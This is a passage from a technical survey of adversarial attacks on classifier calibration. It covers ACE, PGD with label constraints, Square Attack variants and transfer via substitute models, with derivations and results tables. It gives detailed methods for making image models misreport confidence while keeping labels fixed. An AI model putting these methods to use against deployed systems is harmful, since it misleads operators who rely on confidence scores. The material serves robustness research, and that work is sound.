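$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log p_j$$

This loss penalises any class whose probability is close to zero, so a two-way tie gives a high loss when there are other classes. With four classes, probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 give a loss of 2.66, while four equal probabilities give the minimum, 1.39. The margin loss is zero in both cases. Dang and colleagues use a closely related measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from uniform, in their graph attack. Against an ensemble of models, an attacker can also target the variance between the members' predictions.

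However, a perfectly uniform output is also the point at which the label is least secure, because the slightest further change puts another class in front. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, deal with this by adding a second term that rewards the true class G:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_G + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}$$

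The weight λ sets the balance between a safe label and a low confidence. The gradient of a cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is the class's probability minus its target probability. The target is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others in the first term, and 1/K for every class in the second. Adding the two gradients and setting the sum to zero gives the probabilities at the minimum:

$$p_G = \frac{1 + \lambda/K}{1 + \lambda}, \qquad p_j = \frac{\lambda/K}{1 + \lambda} \ \text{ for every other class}$$

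The true class's probability exceeds that of every other class by 1/(1 + λ). With ten classes and λ = 5, the true class has a confidence of 0.25 and each of the other nine has about 0.083. With 100 classes and the same λ, the confidence would be 0.175, far below the 0.5 of a two-way tie.

A larger λ lowers the confidence further but leaves a smaller margin. Cheng and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and settled on 5. Accuracy fell as λ rose, because an attack with a limited number of steps does not land exactly on the minimum. In one of their examples, with a perturbation bound of 0.03, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet still classified a Samoyed correctly, but its confidence dropped from 40.1% to 2.3%.

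Their attack targets the true label instead of holding the original label fixed, so it can correct a mistake and is not strictly a calibration attack. In one of their examples, a network classified a picture of a mosque as a water tower with 67.2% confidence. After the attack, it classified the picture correctly with 4.7% confidence. To preserve every prediction, an attacker could replace G with the predicted class and reject any step that changed the prediction. The attacker would then not need the true labels either.

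It is unclear how much lower this loss gets in practice than the margin loss. Cheng and colleagues' tables for comparing their attack with the underconfidence attack on CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet contain no numbers.

### Why confidence is harder to raise than to lower

The softmax function makes some changes in confidence more expensive than others. Write S for the sum of the exponentials, so that $p_k = e^{r_k}/S$. Differentiating with respect to the predicted class's own logit gives

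$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial r_k} = \frac{e^{r_k}}{S} - \frac{e^{2r_k}}{S^2} = p_k(1 - p_k)$$

This slope is 0.25 when the confidence is 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9, and about 0.01 at 0.99. At high confidence the softmax is saturated, so even a large increase in the logit barely changes the probability. Saturation initially hinders attacks in either direction, but each step becomes more effective as the attacker lowers the confidence and less effective as the attacker raises it.

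FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does not make their steps smaller, but each step changes the loss less. If the confidence is so high that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, the computed gradient of the overconfidence loss is zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

Obadinma and colleagues used their black-box attack both to raise and to lower confidence. Their overall results don't show which is easier, because the starting points differ too much. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, the overconfidence attack took 16.0 queries on average and the underconfidence attack took 74.3. But the median for the overconfidence attack was a single query, presumably because confidence on most images was already close to 99% and barely had to be raised.

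They therefore ran a matched test. They selected about 94 images with confidence within one percentage point of 80% and 186 within one point of 90%, then counted the queries needed to move each image's confidence ten points up or down. The last column of the table is calculated from the nominal start and end points, with 99% as the end point for the rise from 90% because softmax can't reach 100%.

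| Start | Change sought | Average queries | Average confidence reached | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Down 10 points | 8.5 | 77.9% | 0.81 |
| 90% | Up 10 points | 36.5 | 99.0% | 2.40 |
| 80% | Down 10 points | 6.5 | 67.9% | 0.54 |
| 80% | Up 10 points | 9.8 | 91.3% | 0.81 |

Raising the confidence took more than four times as many queries from 90%, and one and a half times as many from 80%. Much of this comes from measuring the change in percentage points. The log-odds of a confidence p are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and for the predicted class they equal

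$$\ln\frac{p_k}{1 - p_k} = r_k - \ln\sum_{j \ne k} e^{r_j}$$

If the other logits stay the same, the log-odds rise by exactly as much as the predicted class's logit. They are therefore a better measure of how far the attacker has to move the network's output. A fall from 90% to 80% lowers the log-odds by 0.81, while a rise from 90% to 99% raises them by 2.40, about three times as much.

From a starting confidence of 80%, the attack needed about 12 queries per unit of log-odds in both directions, so the log-odds explain the whole difference. From 90%, it needed about 10 queries per unit to lower confidence and about 15 to raise it, so the log-odds explain only part of the difference.

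Other models and datasets show a wider gap than the log-odds can explain. Starting from 90% confidence, attacks on ResNet-50 needed an average of 39.4 queries to lower confidence and 225.6 to raise it on Caltech-101, and 11.7 and 98.5 on GTSRB. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the averages were 20.0 and 883.7. The 883.7 average is identical to the median, which suggests that only one or two images in each run reached the target. Small perturbations apparently cannot raise this transformer's confidence much above its usual level, although they can easily lower it.

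### A study that found overconfidence easier

Cheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, that overconfidence is easier to induce than underconfidence. They measure miscalibration with a score that is positive when a model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. (Their printed formula reverses these signs.) Unlike ECE, the score keeps the sign of each bin's gap, so it reduces to average confidence minus accuracy. An ordinary PGD attack on a ResNet-18 produced a score of 0.85 at a perturbation bound of 0.02, while their own attack produced negative scores of smaller magnitude.

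The difference arises because PGD can change the predicted labels. The score is average confidence minus accuracy, and confidence cannot exceed 1, so a score of 0.85 means that accuracy has fallen to 15% or less. Most of the apparent overconfidence is therefore lost accuracy. If the labels had to stay the same, a classifier with 95% accuracy on ten classes could score no higher than 0.05, while an underconfidence attack could lower its score to −0.85.

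Cheng and colleagues' explanation for their result also depends on changing labels. They argue that the two aims of an ordinary attack agree, because taking probability away from the true class lowers accuracy and lets another class receive very high probability. In their own attack the aims conflict, because lowering the top probability risks changing a correct label. This is a fair explanation of why a label attack produces confident errors so readily. Under a label constraint, however, the ordinary attack can only raise confidence in errors that the model already makes, so the study does not contradict the matched test.

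The underconfidence can be large. With access to the model's gradients and a bound of 0.03, the attack gave scores of −0.69 on ResNet-18, −0.72 on MobileNet (a network designed for phones) and −0.24 on VGG19 (an older image classifier).

Cheng and colleagues also used their attack for training, in a method they call inverse adversarial training. They generated correctly labelled, low-confidence images during training and trained a ResNet-18 on them with the ordinary loss, which favours high confidence in the true class. In a comparison with several existing methods on CIFAR-10, under bounds from 0.02 to 0.1, the resulting network resisted their underconfidence attack best overall. Standard adversarial training gave some protection. Two methods that train a network to give low confidence on altered images made it more vulnerable, which is unsurprising because the attack also aims to lower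 confidence on such images.

Inverse training alone only partly protected networks against ordinary PGD. Networks trained with both inverse and standard adversarial training were as accurate under PGD as those given only standard adversarial training. They also resisted the underconfidence attack about as well as networks given only inverse training, or slightly better at bounds below 0.08. Cheng and colleagues present these comparisons only as curves, with no table of values. They tested resistance to underconfidence with the same loss they used to generate the training images, so a network trained this way might still be vulnerable to an attack that minimises the margin instead.

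## How gradient attacks keep the predicted label fixed

A perturbation bound does not keep the label fixed. It limits how far each pixel can move, but the decision boundary may lie well within that distance. Ordinary adversarial attacks change labels under the same kind of bound. A calibration attack therefore needs the label constraint as a separate rule, and Obadinma and colleagues write the two as separate conditions. If k is the class that the model predicts for the original image, and $r_j$ is the logit for class j, the altered image must satisfy both

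$$\|\tilde{x} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_k(\tilde{x}) > \max_{j \ne k} r_j(\tilde{x})$$

The attacker can enforce the bound without the model by clipping pixel values, but has to run the model on the altered image to check the predicted label.

### A two-class linear example

Suppose a model has two classes and its margin, meaning the predicted class's logit minus the other one, is a linear function of the input, $m(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The confidence is then $1/(1 + e^{-m})$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$. If no pixel can move by more than $\epsilon$, the largest possible change is

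$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \|w\|_1$$

The attacker does this by moving every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. FGSM takes this same step, so a single signed step is the best possible attack on a linear model.

Take an image with a margin of 2, and weights whose absolute values sum to 50.

| Bound | Lowest margin | Confidence | Highest margin | Confidence |
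|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | label flips | 4.5 | 0.99 |

The margin reaches zero at a step of 2/50 = 0.04. To lower the confidence without changing the label, an attacker must keep the step below 0.04, even if the bound allows 0.05. Raising the confidence moves the input away from the decision boundary, so the attacker can use the whole bound.

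The largest step that keeps the label differs from image to image. In the same model, an image with a margin of 0.5 changes label at a step of 0.01, while one with a margin of 6 keeps its label up to 0.12. If the attacker uses one step size for all images, it will either change the labels of the doubtful ones or do less damage than it could to the confident ones. In deep networks, the gradient also changes from place to place, so a long step can end in another class even if it initially moves away from the boundary. The attacker therefore has to check the label whether it steps toward the boundary or away from it.

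### One step, halved until the label holds

Galil and El-Yaniv solve this with an algorithm that they call Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE). With full access to the model, it works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's confidence in its predicted class with respect to the input, and keep only the sign, $\eta$.
2. If the prediction is correct, try $\tilde{x} = x - \epsilon\eta$, which should lower the confidence. If it is wrong, try $\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\eta$, which should raise it.
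3. Run the model on $\tilde{x}$. If the label is the same as before, return $\tilde{x}$ and stop.
4. If the label has changed, multiply $\epsilon$ by a decay factor and go back to step 2 with the same $\eta$.
5. If the maximum number of attempts runs out, return the original image.

The experiments used a decay factor of 0.5 and at most 15 attempts. ACE needs only one backward pass per image, since each retry reuses the same direction. It also cannot change the predicted label on an ordinary network, because it can always return the original image.

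Halving is a coarse way to search. In the linear example with a bound of 0.05, the first attempt flips the label and the second, at 0.025, succeeds with a margin of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.68. The attack never tries a value between 0.025 and 0.04. Starting at 0.039 would have lowered the confidence to 0.51, so the larger bound produces a weaker attack. A decay factor of 0.9 would stop at about 0.036, with a confidence of 0.54. Galil and El-Yaniv did not tune these settings, and they expect a finer search to do better. They write that this requires a "smaller" decay factor, but the algorithm multiplies by that factor, so they must mean one closer to 1.

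The appendix to Galil and El-Yaniv's paper gives white-box results for five ImageNet networks that use the softmax probability as their confidence. The table shows the AURC at each bound. The last two columns, calculated from each network's error rate, give the AURC for a random ranking and for one that places every error above every correct prediction.

| Network (accuracy) | No attack | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | Random order | Worst order |
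|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (76.0%) | 0.070 | 0.086 | 0.269 | 0.555 | 0.240 | 0.582 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (77.7%) | 0.069 | 0.081 | 0.292 | 0.553 | 0.223 | 0.558 |
| MobileNetV2 (71.9%) | 0.090 | 0.112 | 0.377 | 0.625 | 0.282 | 0.638 |
| DenseNet-161 (77.2%) | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.261 | 0.522 | 0.229 | 0.566 |
| VGG16 (73.5%) | 0.081 | 0.103 | 0.362 | 0.572 | 0.265 | 0.617 |

At a bound of 0.0005, all five networks ranked their predictions worse than random. At 0.005, the AURC was between 92% and 99% of the worst possible value. The Brier score roughly doubled, and NLL roughly tripled or more. Accuracy did not change at any bound.

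EfficientNet came closest to a complete reversal. At 0.005, almost all of the most confident 20% of its predictions were wrong. In their introduction, Galil and El-Yaniv describe what seems to be the same result as about 20% of the most confident predictions being wrong, but the AURC supports the more severe description. EfficientNet is wrong 22.3% of the time, so the worst possible ranking would put all its errors in the most confident 22.3% of predictions. Its AURC of 0.553 is within 1% of the value for that ranking. In one of their examples, the network correctly labels a tank with high confidence and mislabels a pair of binoculars as a tank with low confidence. After the attack, it gives both images the same label but is more confident about the binoculars than about the tank.

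At the two smaller bounds, ACE used at least 77% of the allowed step on average. At 0.005, the average step was about half the bound or less, ranging from 0.0018 on VGG16 to 0.0026 on EfficientNet. ACE moves wrongly classified images away from the decision boundary, so it can probably use the full step on almost all of them. If it did so for every wrongly classified image on ResNet-50, it moved the correctly classified ones by only about 0.0014 on average, roughly a third of the difference between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

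An image file with 255 brightness steps cannot store a perturbation as small as 0.0005. If the original pixel values lie exactly on those steps, rounding will remove the change altogether. The results at the smaller bounds therefore apply to an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers directly to the model. An attacker who can only upload an image file would need to change the pixels that matter by at least one full step, about 0.004.

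### Why PGD stalls

PGD takes repeated steps, so it should be able to get closer to the decision boundary than a single step can. Obadinma and colleagues built their white-box calibration attack on PGD, with a perturbation bound of 0.05, ten steps, and a step size of 5/255, or about 0.0196. Three full steps in the same direction are enough to reach that bound.

An attack can keep the predicted label fixed by undoing any step that changes it, but Obadinma and colleagues report that this obvious method often works poorly because it blocks so many updates. The steps that would change the confidence most are also the most likely to change the label.

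Without added randomness, PGD also gets stuck under this rule once it rejects a step. It returns to the previous image, which gives the same gradient and therefore the same step, so it rejects that step again. Suppose an image in the linear model has a margin of 1.5. The first step lowers the margin to 0.52. The second would lower it to −0.46, so the attack rejects that step, and the remaining eight attempts fail in the same way. The confidence stays at 0.63. A random search can use the same rule without getting stuck, because its next proposal will be different.

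Obadinma and colleagues avoid the problem by using a dropout mask to discard a random share of the pixel changes after each iteration. The most effective dropout values were 0.95 for the underconfidence attack, which leaves about one pixel change in twenty, and 0.2 for the overconfidence attack, which leaves four in five. The difference makes sense, since only the underconfidence attack moves the input towards the decision boundary. The mask weakens each step. It also makes each attempt differ from the last, so a rejected step no longer ends the attack.

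However, weaker steps can limit the damage to calibration. Obadinma and colleagues say this happened with their PGD attack, which often did less damage than their black-box attack.

### Other ways to stay on the right side

An attacker could also shorten the step after a rejection, as ACE does, but then take more steps from the new image. Programmers call this backtracking. Galil and El-Yaniv propose an iterative version of ACE as future work, partly because it would use more of the allowed perturbation.

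The next table shows the result of each rule for an image with a margin of 1.5 and a starting confidence of 0.82, under a bound of 0.05. These are calculations for the linear model, not experimental results. The PGD rows assume up to ten attempts, starting with a step of 5/255, and the dropout row assumes that all pixels have equally large weights. The second column of results is for a model that is ten times as sensitive.

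| Rule | Confidence reached, weights sum to 50 | Confidence reached, weights sum to 500 |
|---|---|---|
| One step, halved until the label holds (ACE) | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| PGD, undo any step that flips the label | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| PGD, undo flips and drop 95% of each update | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| PGD, undo flips and halve the step each time | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| The same, but always keep a margin of at least 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

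Dropping 95% of the updates is the worst choice for the less sensitive model, because ten steps are then too few to get near the boundary. It works very well for the sensitive model, where plain rejection never changes the image because even the first step flips the label. Real networks probably behave more like the sensitive model. With a bound of 0.005, ACE's average step on ImageNet was about a tenth of the PGD attack's 5/255, so a full PGD step would probably often overshoot. This would explain why Obadinma and colleagues found such heavy dropout useful. They could probably have used smaller steps instead, since for a linear model with equal weights, dropping 95% of the changes has the same average effect on the margin as dividing the step by 20.

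Backtracking does well in both columns because it adapts to the model. The attacker does not need to know in advance how sensitive the network is or how close the image is to the decision boundary. Each rejected step requires one extra run of the model, which matters little to an attacker who already has the gradients.

Another option is to put the label constraint into the loss, as a penalty on small margins. To lower the confidence $p_k$ while keeping a margin of at least $m_0$, the attacker can minimise

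$$p_k(\tilde{x}) + \mu \max\big(0,\; m_0 - m(\tilde{x})\big)$$

The penalty is zero until the margin falls below $m_0$. With two classes, confidence changes with the margin at a rate of $p_k(1 - p_k)$, which is at most 0.25. If $\mu$ is larger than 0.25, the penalty outweighs any gain from going below $m_0$, and the gradient points back towards $m_0$.

A penalty does not guarantee that the predicted label stays fixed. Steps of a fixed size can jump back and forth across the decision boundary, and the last one may end on the wrong side. Similarly, the loss that Cheng and colleagues use rewards the true class, but accuracy still fell. An attacker who uses a penalty still has to check the labels and keep the best image whose label is unchanged.

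*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) applies a method of this kind to models that answer questions about images. The constraint is stricter than a classifier's because the model's entire written answer has to stay the same. The model produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position the chosen token's logit must exceed the next-highest logit by a fixed amount. The PGD attack may pass through images that change the answer, but it returns the image that worsens the confidence most while preserving the answer, or the original image if none does.

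Letting the attack temporarily cross the decision boundary can help when the boundary is curved, because the gradient on the other side may lead back to a better point on the original side. Crossing it would not help in a linear model, because the gradient is the same everywhere.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also check the answer after the attack has finished. They save the altered image with 8 bits per colour value, as in an ordinary image file, and generate the answer again from the saved version. They discard any item whose new answer doesn't exactly match the original, which removes at most 1.3% of items for any combination of model and dataset. This makes their attack more realistic than one that depends on unrounded pixel values.

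The required lead protects the label from this rounding. Saving an image can move each pixel by up to half a brightness step, about 0.002, which can change the margin by 0.098 in the linear model with weights summing to 50. If an attacker stopped at a margin of 0.05, the saved image could have a different label. A margin of 0.1 would be safe, and it raises the lowest possible confidence only from 0.50 to 0.525. If the operator's threshold is 0.7, the attack works just as well with this margin, because the confidence can still fall far below the threshold.

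### How damage grows with the bound

The linear model also shows why a larger bound eventually stops helping. For a correct prediction with margin m, the lowest confidence that keeps the label is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\max(0,\; m - \epsilon\|w\|_1)}}$$

This confidence falls as $\epsilon$ grows, then stays at 0.5 once $\epsilon$ reaches $m/\|w\|_1$. Test images reach 0.5 at different values of $\epsilon$, so ECE should rise quickly while many of them are still losing confidence and level off once most have reached 0.5.

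Obadinma and colleagues found this pattern when they ran their black-box attacks with bounds of 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. On CIFAR-100, ECE rose sharply and soon reached a plateau for both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The maximum miscalibration attack harmed calibration most at every bound. The underconfidence attack gained little from larger bounds because it had already lowered confidence almost as far as it could with small ones. On Caltech-101 and the GTSRB traffic sign dataset, ECE followed a similar curve but rose less.

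With ACE, a larger bound can reduce the damage. Galil and El-Yaniv tested this on MobileNetV2, with a confidence score based on how much the network's predictions vary when parts of it are randomly switched off. Raising the bound from 0.005 to 0.05 increased ACE's average step from 0.0019 to 0.0138 but lowered the AURC under white-box attack from 0.624 to 0.445.

They had noticed a similar effect in some of their black-box results, and suggested that it might be inherent to black-box attacks or might come from overly large steps. The white-box result supports the second explanation. Over a long step, the original gradient no longer gives the right direction, and ACE checks only that the label is the same, not that the confidence has moved the right way. Obadinma and colleagues' attack largely avoids this problem by accepting a change only if it also reduces the loss.

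The same bound can also have very different effects on different datasets. In the linear model, the largest change in the margin is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so it tends to grow with the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, while ImageNet networks usually take 150,528. ACE at 0.0005 made the ranking worse than random on all five ImageNet networks, but a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 still ranked its predictions fairly well, with an AURC of 0.016 against 0.050 for a random order. Accuracy, the number of classes and the networks also differ between these datasets, so the number of pixels is only one likely cause.

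### Bounds on the total change

Some attacks instead bound the l2 norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, which limits the total size of the perturbation. The attacker can then change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. For a linear model, the best step is proportional to the weights instead of their signs, and the largest change in the margin is $\epsilon\|w\|_2$.

Neither an l2 bound nor an l-infinity bound guarantees that the predicted label stays fixed, so the attacker needs a separate constraint. The same checks work for both norms, and only the step direction and projection method differ.

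Obadinma and colleagues ran their black-box attack with an l-infinity bound of 0.05 and an l2 bound of 5.0. The table gives ECE after the maximum miscalibration attack.

| Dataset | Network | l-infinity, 0.05 | l2, 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 0.606 | 0.496 |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer | 0.616 | 0.405 |
| Caltech-101 | ResNet-50 | 0.397 | 0.143 |
| Caltech-101 | Vision transformer | 0.415 | 0.224 |
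| GTSRB | ResNet-50 | 0.419 | 0.239 |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 0.519 | 0.274 |

They conclude that the l-infinity attacks are more effective, but the l-infinity bound allows a larger perturbation than the l2 bound. Their images had 224 × 224 pixels and three colours. Changing all 150,528 values by 0.05 gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of 19.4, almost four times the l2 bound. A perturbation with an l2 norm of 5.0, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by only 0.013. The table therefore doesn't show which norm gives an attacker more power for the same visible change.

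Even a matched comparison would depend on the model. If the linear model spreads its weights evenly over all 150,528 values, $\|w\|_2$ is about 0.13, and an l2 bound of 5.0 can change the margin by at most 0.64, compared with 2.5 for the l-infinity bound of 0.05. If the same total weight is spread evenly over 100 values, $\|w\|_2$ is 5 and the l2 attack can change the margin by up to 25, while the l-infinity limit is still 2.5. To change the margin by 25, the attacker would have to move each of those 100 values by half the brightness range, which could leave visible specks in the image.

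## Black-box attacks and how their strength compares with white-box attacks

The gradient attacks described so far need a copy of the model. Without one, a black-box attacker's options depend on what the system returns for an input image.

| Access | How the attacker finds a harmful change | How the attacker checks the label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and gradients | Computes the model's gradient | Runs the model | ACE and PGD with full access |
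| Probability scores from queries | Tries changes and compares the scores | Reads the label off the scores | Square Attack version of a calibration attack |
| Labels only, plus a substitute model | Computes the substitute's gradient | Queries the target for its label | ACE's black-box version |

A substitute, also called a surrogate or proxy, is another model for the same task to which the attacker has full access. The attacker builds a perturbation on the substitute and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies a stricter setting in which the attacker sends the target no queries while building the perturbation. If the attacker can query the target for labels, they can use those labels to make the substitute more like the target. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) tested this for attacks that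 change labels, and reports that the fooling rate improved by about 3.5% in one evaluation and 5.1% in another.

According to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), attacks that read scores are generally stronger than attacks that read only labels, and harder to defend against. That comparison is about attacks that change labels. Scores are even more useful for attacking calibration, because they show the attacker after every query whether the confidence moved in the right direction. An attacker who sees only labels can confirm that the label is unchanged, but not how the confidence changed.

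Attackers can use scores to estimate the gradient. The attacker changes one colour value slightly, measures how much the loss changes, and repeats this for every other value. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a single gradient would take 150,529 queries. Changing many values at once in random directions takes fewer queries but gives only a rough estimate. Random search needs no gradient estimate. The attacker tries a random change and keeps it if the loss falls.

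### Random squares

The Square Attack is a random search of this kind, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues introduced in *Square Attack* (2019) to make models misclassify images. Obadinma and colleagues turned it into a calibration attack that works as follows:

1. Query the model with the original image, and record the predicted class k and the loss. The loss is the margin for an underconfidence attack, or the distance of the confidence from 1 for an overconfidence attack.
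2. Pick a square at a random position. For each of the three colours, choose +ε or −ε at random, and set every pixel in the square to its original value plus that amount.
3. Query the model with the new image.
4. Keep the new image if the loss has fallen and the predicted class is still k. Otherwise go back to the previous image.
5. Stop if the loss is below 0.01 or the iterations have run out. Otherwise return to step 2. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

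The original Square Attack starts by covering the whole image with vertical stripes at +ε or −ε. Obadinma and colleagues removed this starting perturbation because it often changed the label before the search began. They kept the original rules for choosing squares. The first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels.

The linear model from the previous section shows why random squares make progress. If no earlier square has touched the area, a new one changes the margin by

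$$\epsilon \sum_{i \in \text{square}} s_i w_i$$

where $s_i$ is the sign chosen for that pixel's colour. Reversing all three signs reverses the change, so half of the possible choices lower the margin and half raise it. An attacker with no gradient will therefore find a useful change about every second query at first.

All the pixels in a square move the same way in each colour, so positive and negative weights within the square partly cancel, which weakens the attack. A gradient attack avoids this by moving every pixel in its own best direction. Smaller squares reduce the cancellation, but it takes more of them to cover the image.

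Each square also changes the output only a little, which makes the label constraint easier to satisfy. If the weights have equal size and their absolute values sum to 50, a square covering 5% of the image can change the margin by at most 0.125 at ε = 0.05. A full PGD step of 5/255 changes it by 0.98. Near the decision boundary the search may still reject many squares, but the next proposal is in a different place and later ones are smaller, so the steps shorten much as they do in backtracking.

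Obadinma and colleagues also ran the ordinary Square Attack on their CIFAR-100 networks, with limits from 100 to 5,000 iterations. It cut accuracy sharply, but the calibration version produced a higher ECE at every limit. A likely reason is that the ordinary attack stops as soon as the label changes, when the wrong class is only slightly ahead and has modest confidence.

### What the attack costs in queries

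The main experiments used ε = 0.05, 500 test images per dataset and at most 1,000 iterations per image, which is a tenth of the Square Attack's default. Obadinma and colleagues reason that the attack needs fewer iterations because it does not have to change the label. Each cell in the table below gives the average number of queries, followed by the median.

| Network and dataset | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration |
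|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 74.3 / 42.7 | 16.0 / 1.0 | 72.9 / 41.5 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 333.8 / 259.7 | 75.7 / 1.0 | 182.6 / 286.5 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 197.5 / 103.0 | 12.1 / 1.0 | 142.1 / 102.2 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 118.5 / 62.0 | 524.7 / 510.5 | 104.8 / 62.7 |
| Vision transformer, Caltech-101 | 325.5 / 273.7 | 52.1 / 1.0 | 150.7 / 269.7 |
| Vision transformer, GTSRB | 169.8 / 88.3 | 94.9 / 3.7 | 137.1 / 88.3 |

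The medians are easier to trust than the averages. On Caltech-101, the maximum miscalibration attack treats 96.6% of ResNet-50's images exactly as the underconfidence attack does, so its average should be at least 322 queries, not 182.6. The inconsistency is larger under an l2 bound, where the average is 40.8 and the median is 227.2 for the same network and dataset. An average of query counts cannot be less than half their median, so the two cannot describe the same set of images. Perhaps the average counts unfinished attacks as zero and the median leaves them out.

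If so, the attack uses more queries than the table shows. An image that never meets the stopping rule uses all 1,000 iterations, and on Caltech-101 many images evidently never met it. But an attacker can save queries by stopping early, and on CIFAR-100 even 100 iterations badly miscalibrated the network.

Larger models usually took more queries to attack. In the maximum miscalibration attack on CIFAR-100, the median number of queries rose from 36.0 for ResNet-18 to 47.0 for ResNet-152, and from 62.7 to 76.3 between two sizes of vision transformer. The damage showed no clear trend with size, with an ECE of 0.531 for ResNet-18, 0.606 for ResNet-50 and 0.539 for ResNet-152.

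The vision transformer's median of 510.5 for overconfidence on CIFAR-100 fits a known weakness of random search. *RobustBlack* (2024), which compares black-box attacks, warns that the Square Attack may be inefficient when the attacker has to push the model towards one particular class. An overconfidence attack must always do this, whereas an underconfidence attack can shift probability to whichever class is easiest.

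### Gradients from a substitute

The black-box version of ACE doesn't need the target's gradients or scores. Galil and El-Yaniv query the target for its predicted label, then compute the gradient of a substitute's confidence in that label. ACE then chooses the direction and shortens the step as in the white-box version, but it must query the target each time it checks the label. In their ImageNet experiments, the substitute was an ensemble of ten ResNet-50 networks that did not include the target.

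With at most 15 attempts per image, this takes at most 16 label queries. Most images probably needed far fewer. Against EfficientNet at ε = 0.005, the average step was 89% of the bound. Any image that failed the first attempt used at most half the bound, so at least 78% of images must have passed on the first attempt, which takes two label queries.

The table compares AURC for the transferred attack and the white-box attack at the same bounds. (Galil and El-Yaniv multiply AURC by 1,000, so 0.437 appears in their paper as 436.9.)

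| Target | No attack | Transfer, 0.0005 | White-box, 0.0005 | Transfer, 0.005 | White-box, 0.005 | Transfer, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.070 | 0.142 | 0.269 | 0.437 | 0.555 | 0.457 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.069 | 0.079 | 0.292 | 0.185 | 0.553 | 0.301 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.090 | 0.104 | 0.377 | 0.237 | 0.625 | 0.318 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.067 | 0.081 | 0.261 | 0.210 | 0.522 | 0.360 |
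| VGG16 | 0.081 | 0.094 | 0.362 | 0.208 | 0.572 | 0.298 |

Accuracy did not change for any network at any bound. The white-box attack did more damage in every comparison. At a bound of 0.005, the transferred attack produced 76% of the white-box attack's increase in AURC on ResNet-50, but 24% to 31% on the other four networks. It made ResNet-50's confidence ranking much worse than random, while the other networks' rankings remained slightly better than random. At 0.05, all five rankings were worse than random.

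ResNet-50 did so badly because the substitutes had the same architecture as the target. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture should expect results more like those in the other four rows. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly warns that, for label-changing attacks, a convenient choice of substitute can make perturbations look more transferable than they are.

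Galil and El-Yaniv tested the effect of the substitute more directly by attacking an ensemble of five ResNet-50s. At a perturbation size of 0.005, AURC rose from 0.064 to 0.279 with other ResNet-50s as substitutes, and to 0.182 with a mixture of EfficientNet, MobileNetV2 and VGG. The attack was weaker when the substitutes' architectures differed from the target's, but it still raised AURC by more than half as much.

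An attacker who doesn't know the architecture might do better with a more varied set of substitutes. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested label-changing attacks that drew four models at a time from a pool of 20 and changed the selection from step to step. This raised transferability by 8.5% over existing attacks with the same amount of computation. Nobody seems to have used this method to attack confidence, and ACE would first need an iterative version because it uses only one gradient.

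### How much a gradient is worth

In the linear model, the loss from using a substitute depends on how often the two models' weights have the same sign. Let the target have weights $w$ and the substitute $v$. A signed step computed on the substitute changes the target's margin by

$$\epsilon \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{sign}(v_i) = \epsilon \|w\|_1 (2a - 1)$$

where $a$ is the share of the target's total absolute weight on which the signs agree. If they agree on all of it, the substitute is as good as the target. If they agree on half, the step does nothing on average. At 60% agreement, the transferred step has a fifth of the full effect, and the attacker needs a bound five times as large to make up for it.

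ACE's results at small bounds give a rough estimate of this factor. On EfficientNet, the transferred attack at 0.0005 produced an AURC of 0.079, while Galil and El-Yaniv's white-box attack produced 0.081 with a bound ten times smaller. The smaller white-box perturbation also did slightly more damage on MobileNetV2, DenseNet and VGG16. On these four models, using the true gradient therefore had slightly more effect than a tenfold increase in the bound. In the linear model, that corresponds to signs agreeing on just under 55% of the weight. The factor was smaller than ten for ResNet-50, which had matching substitutes.

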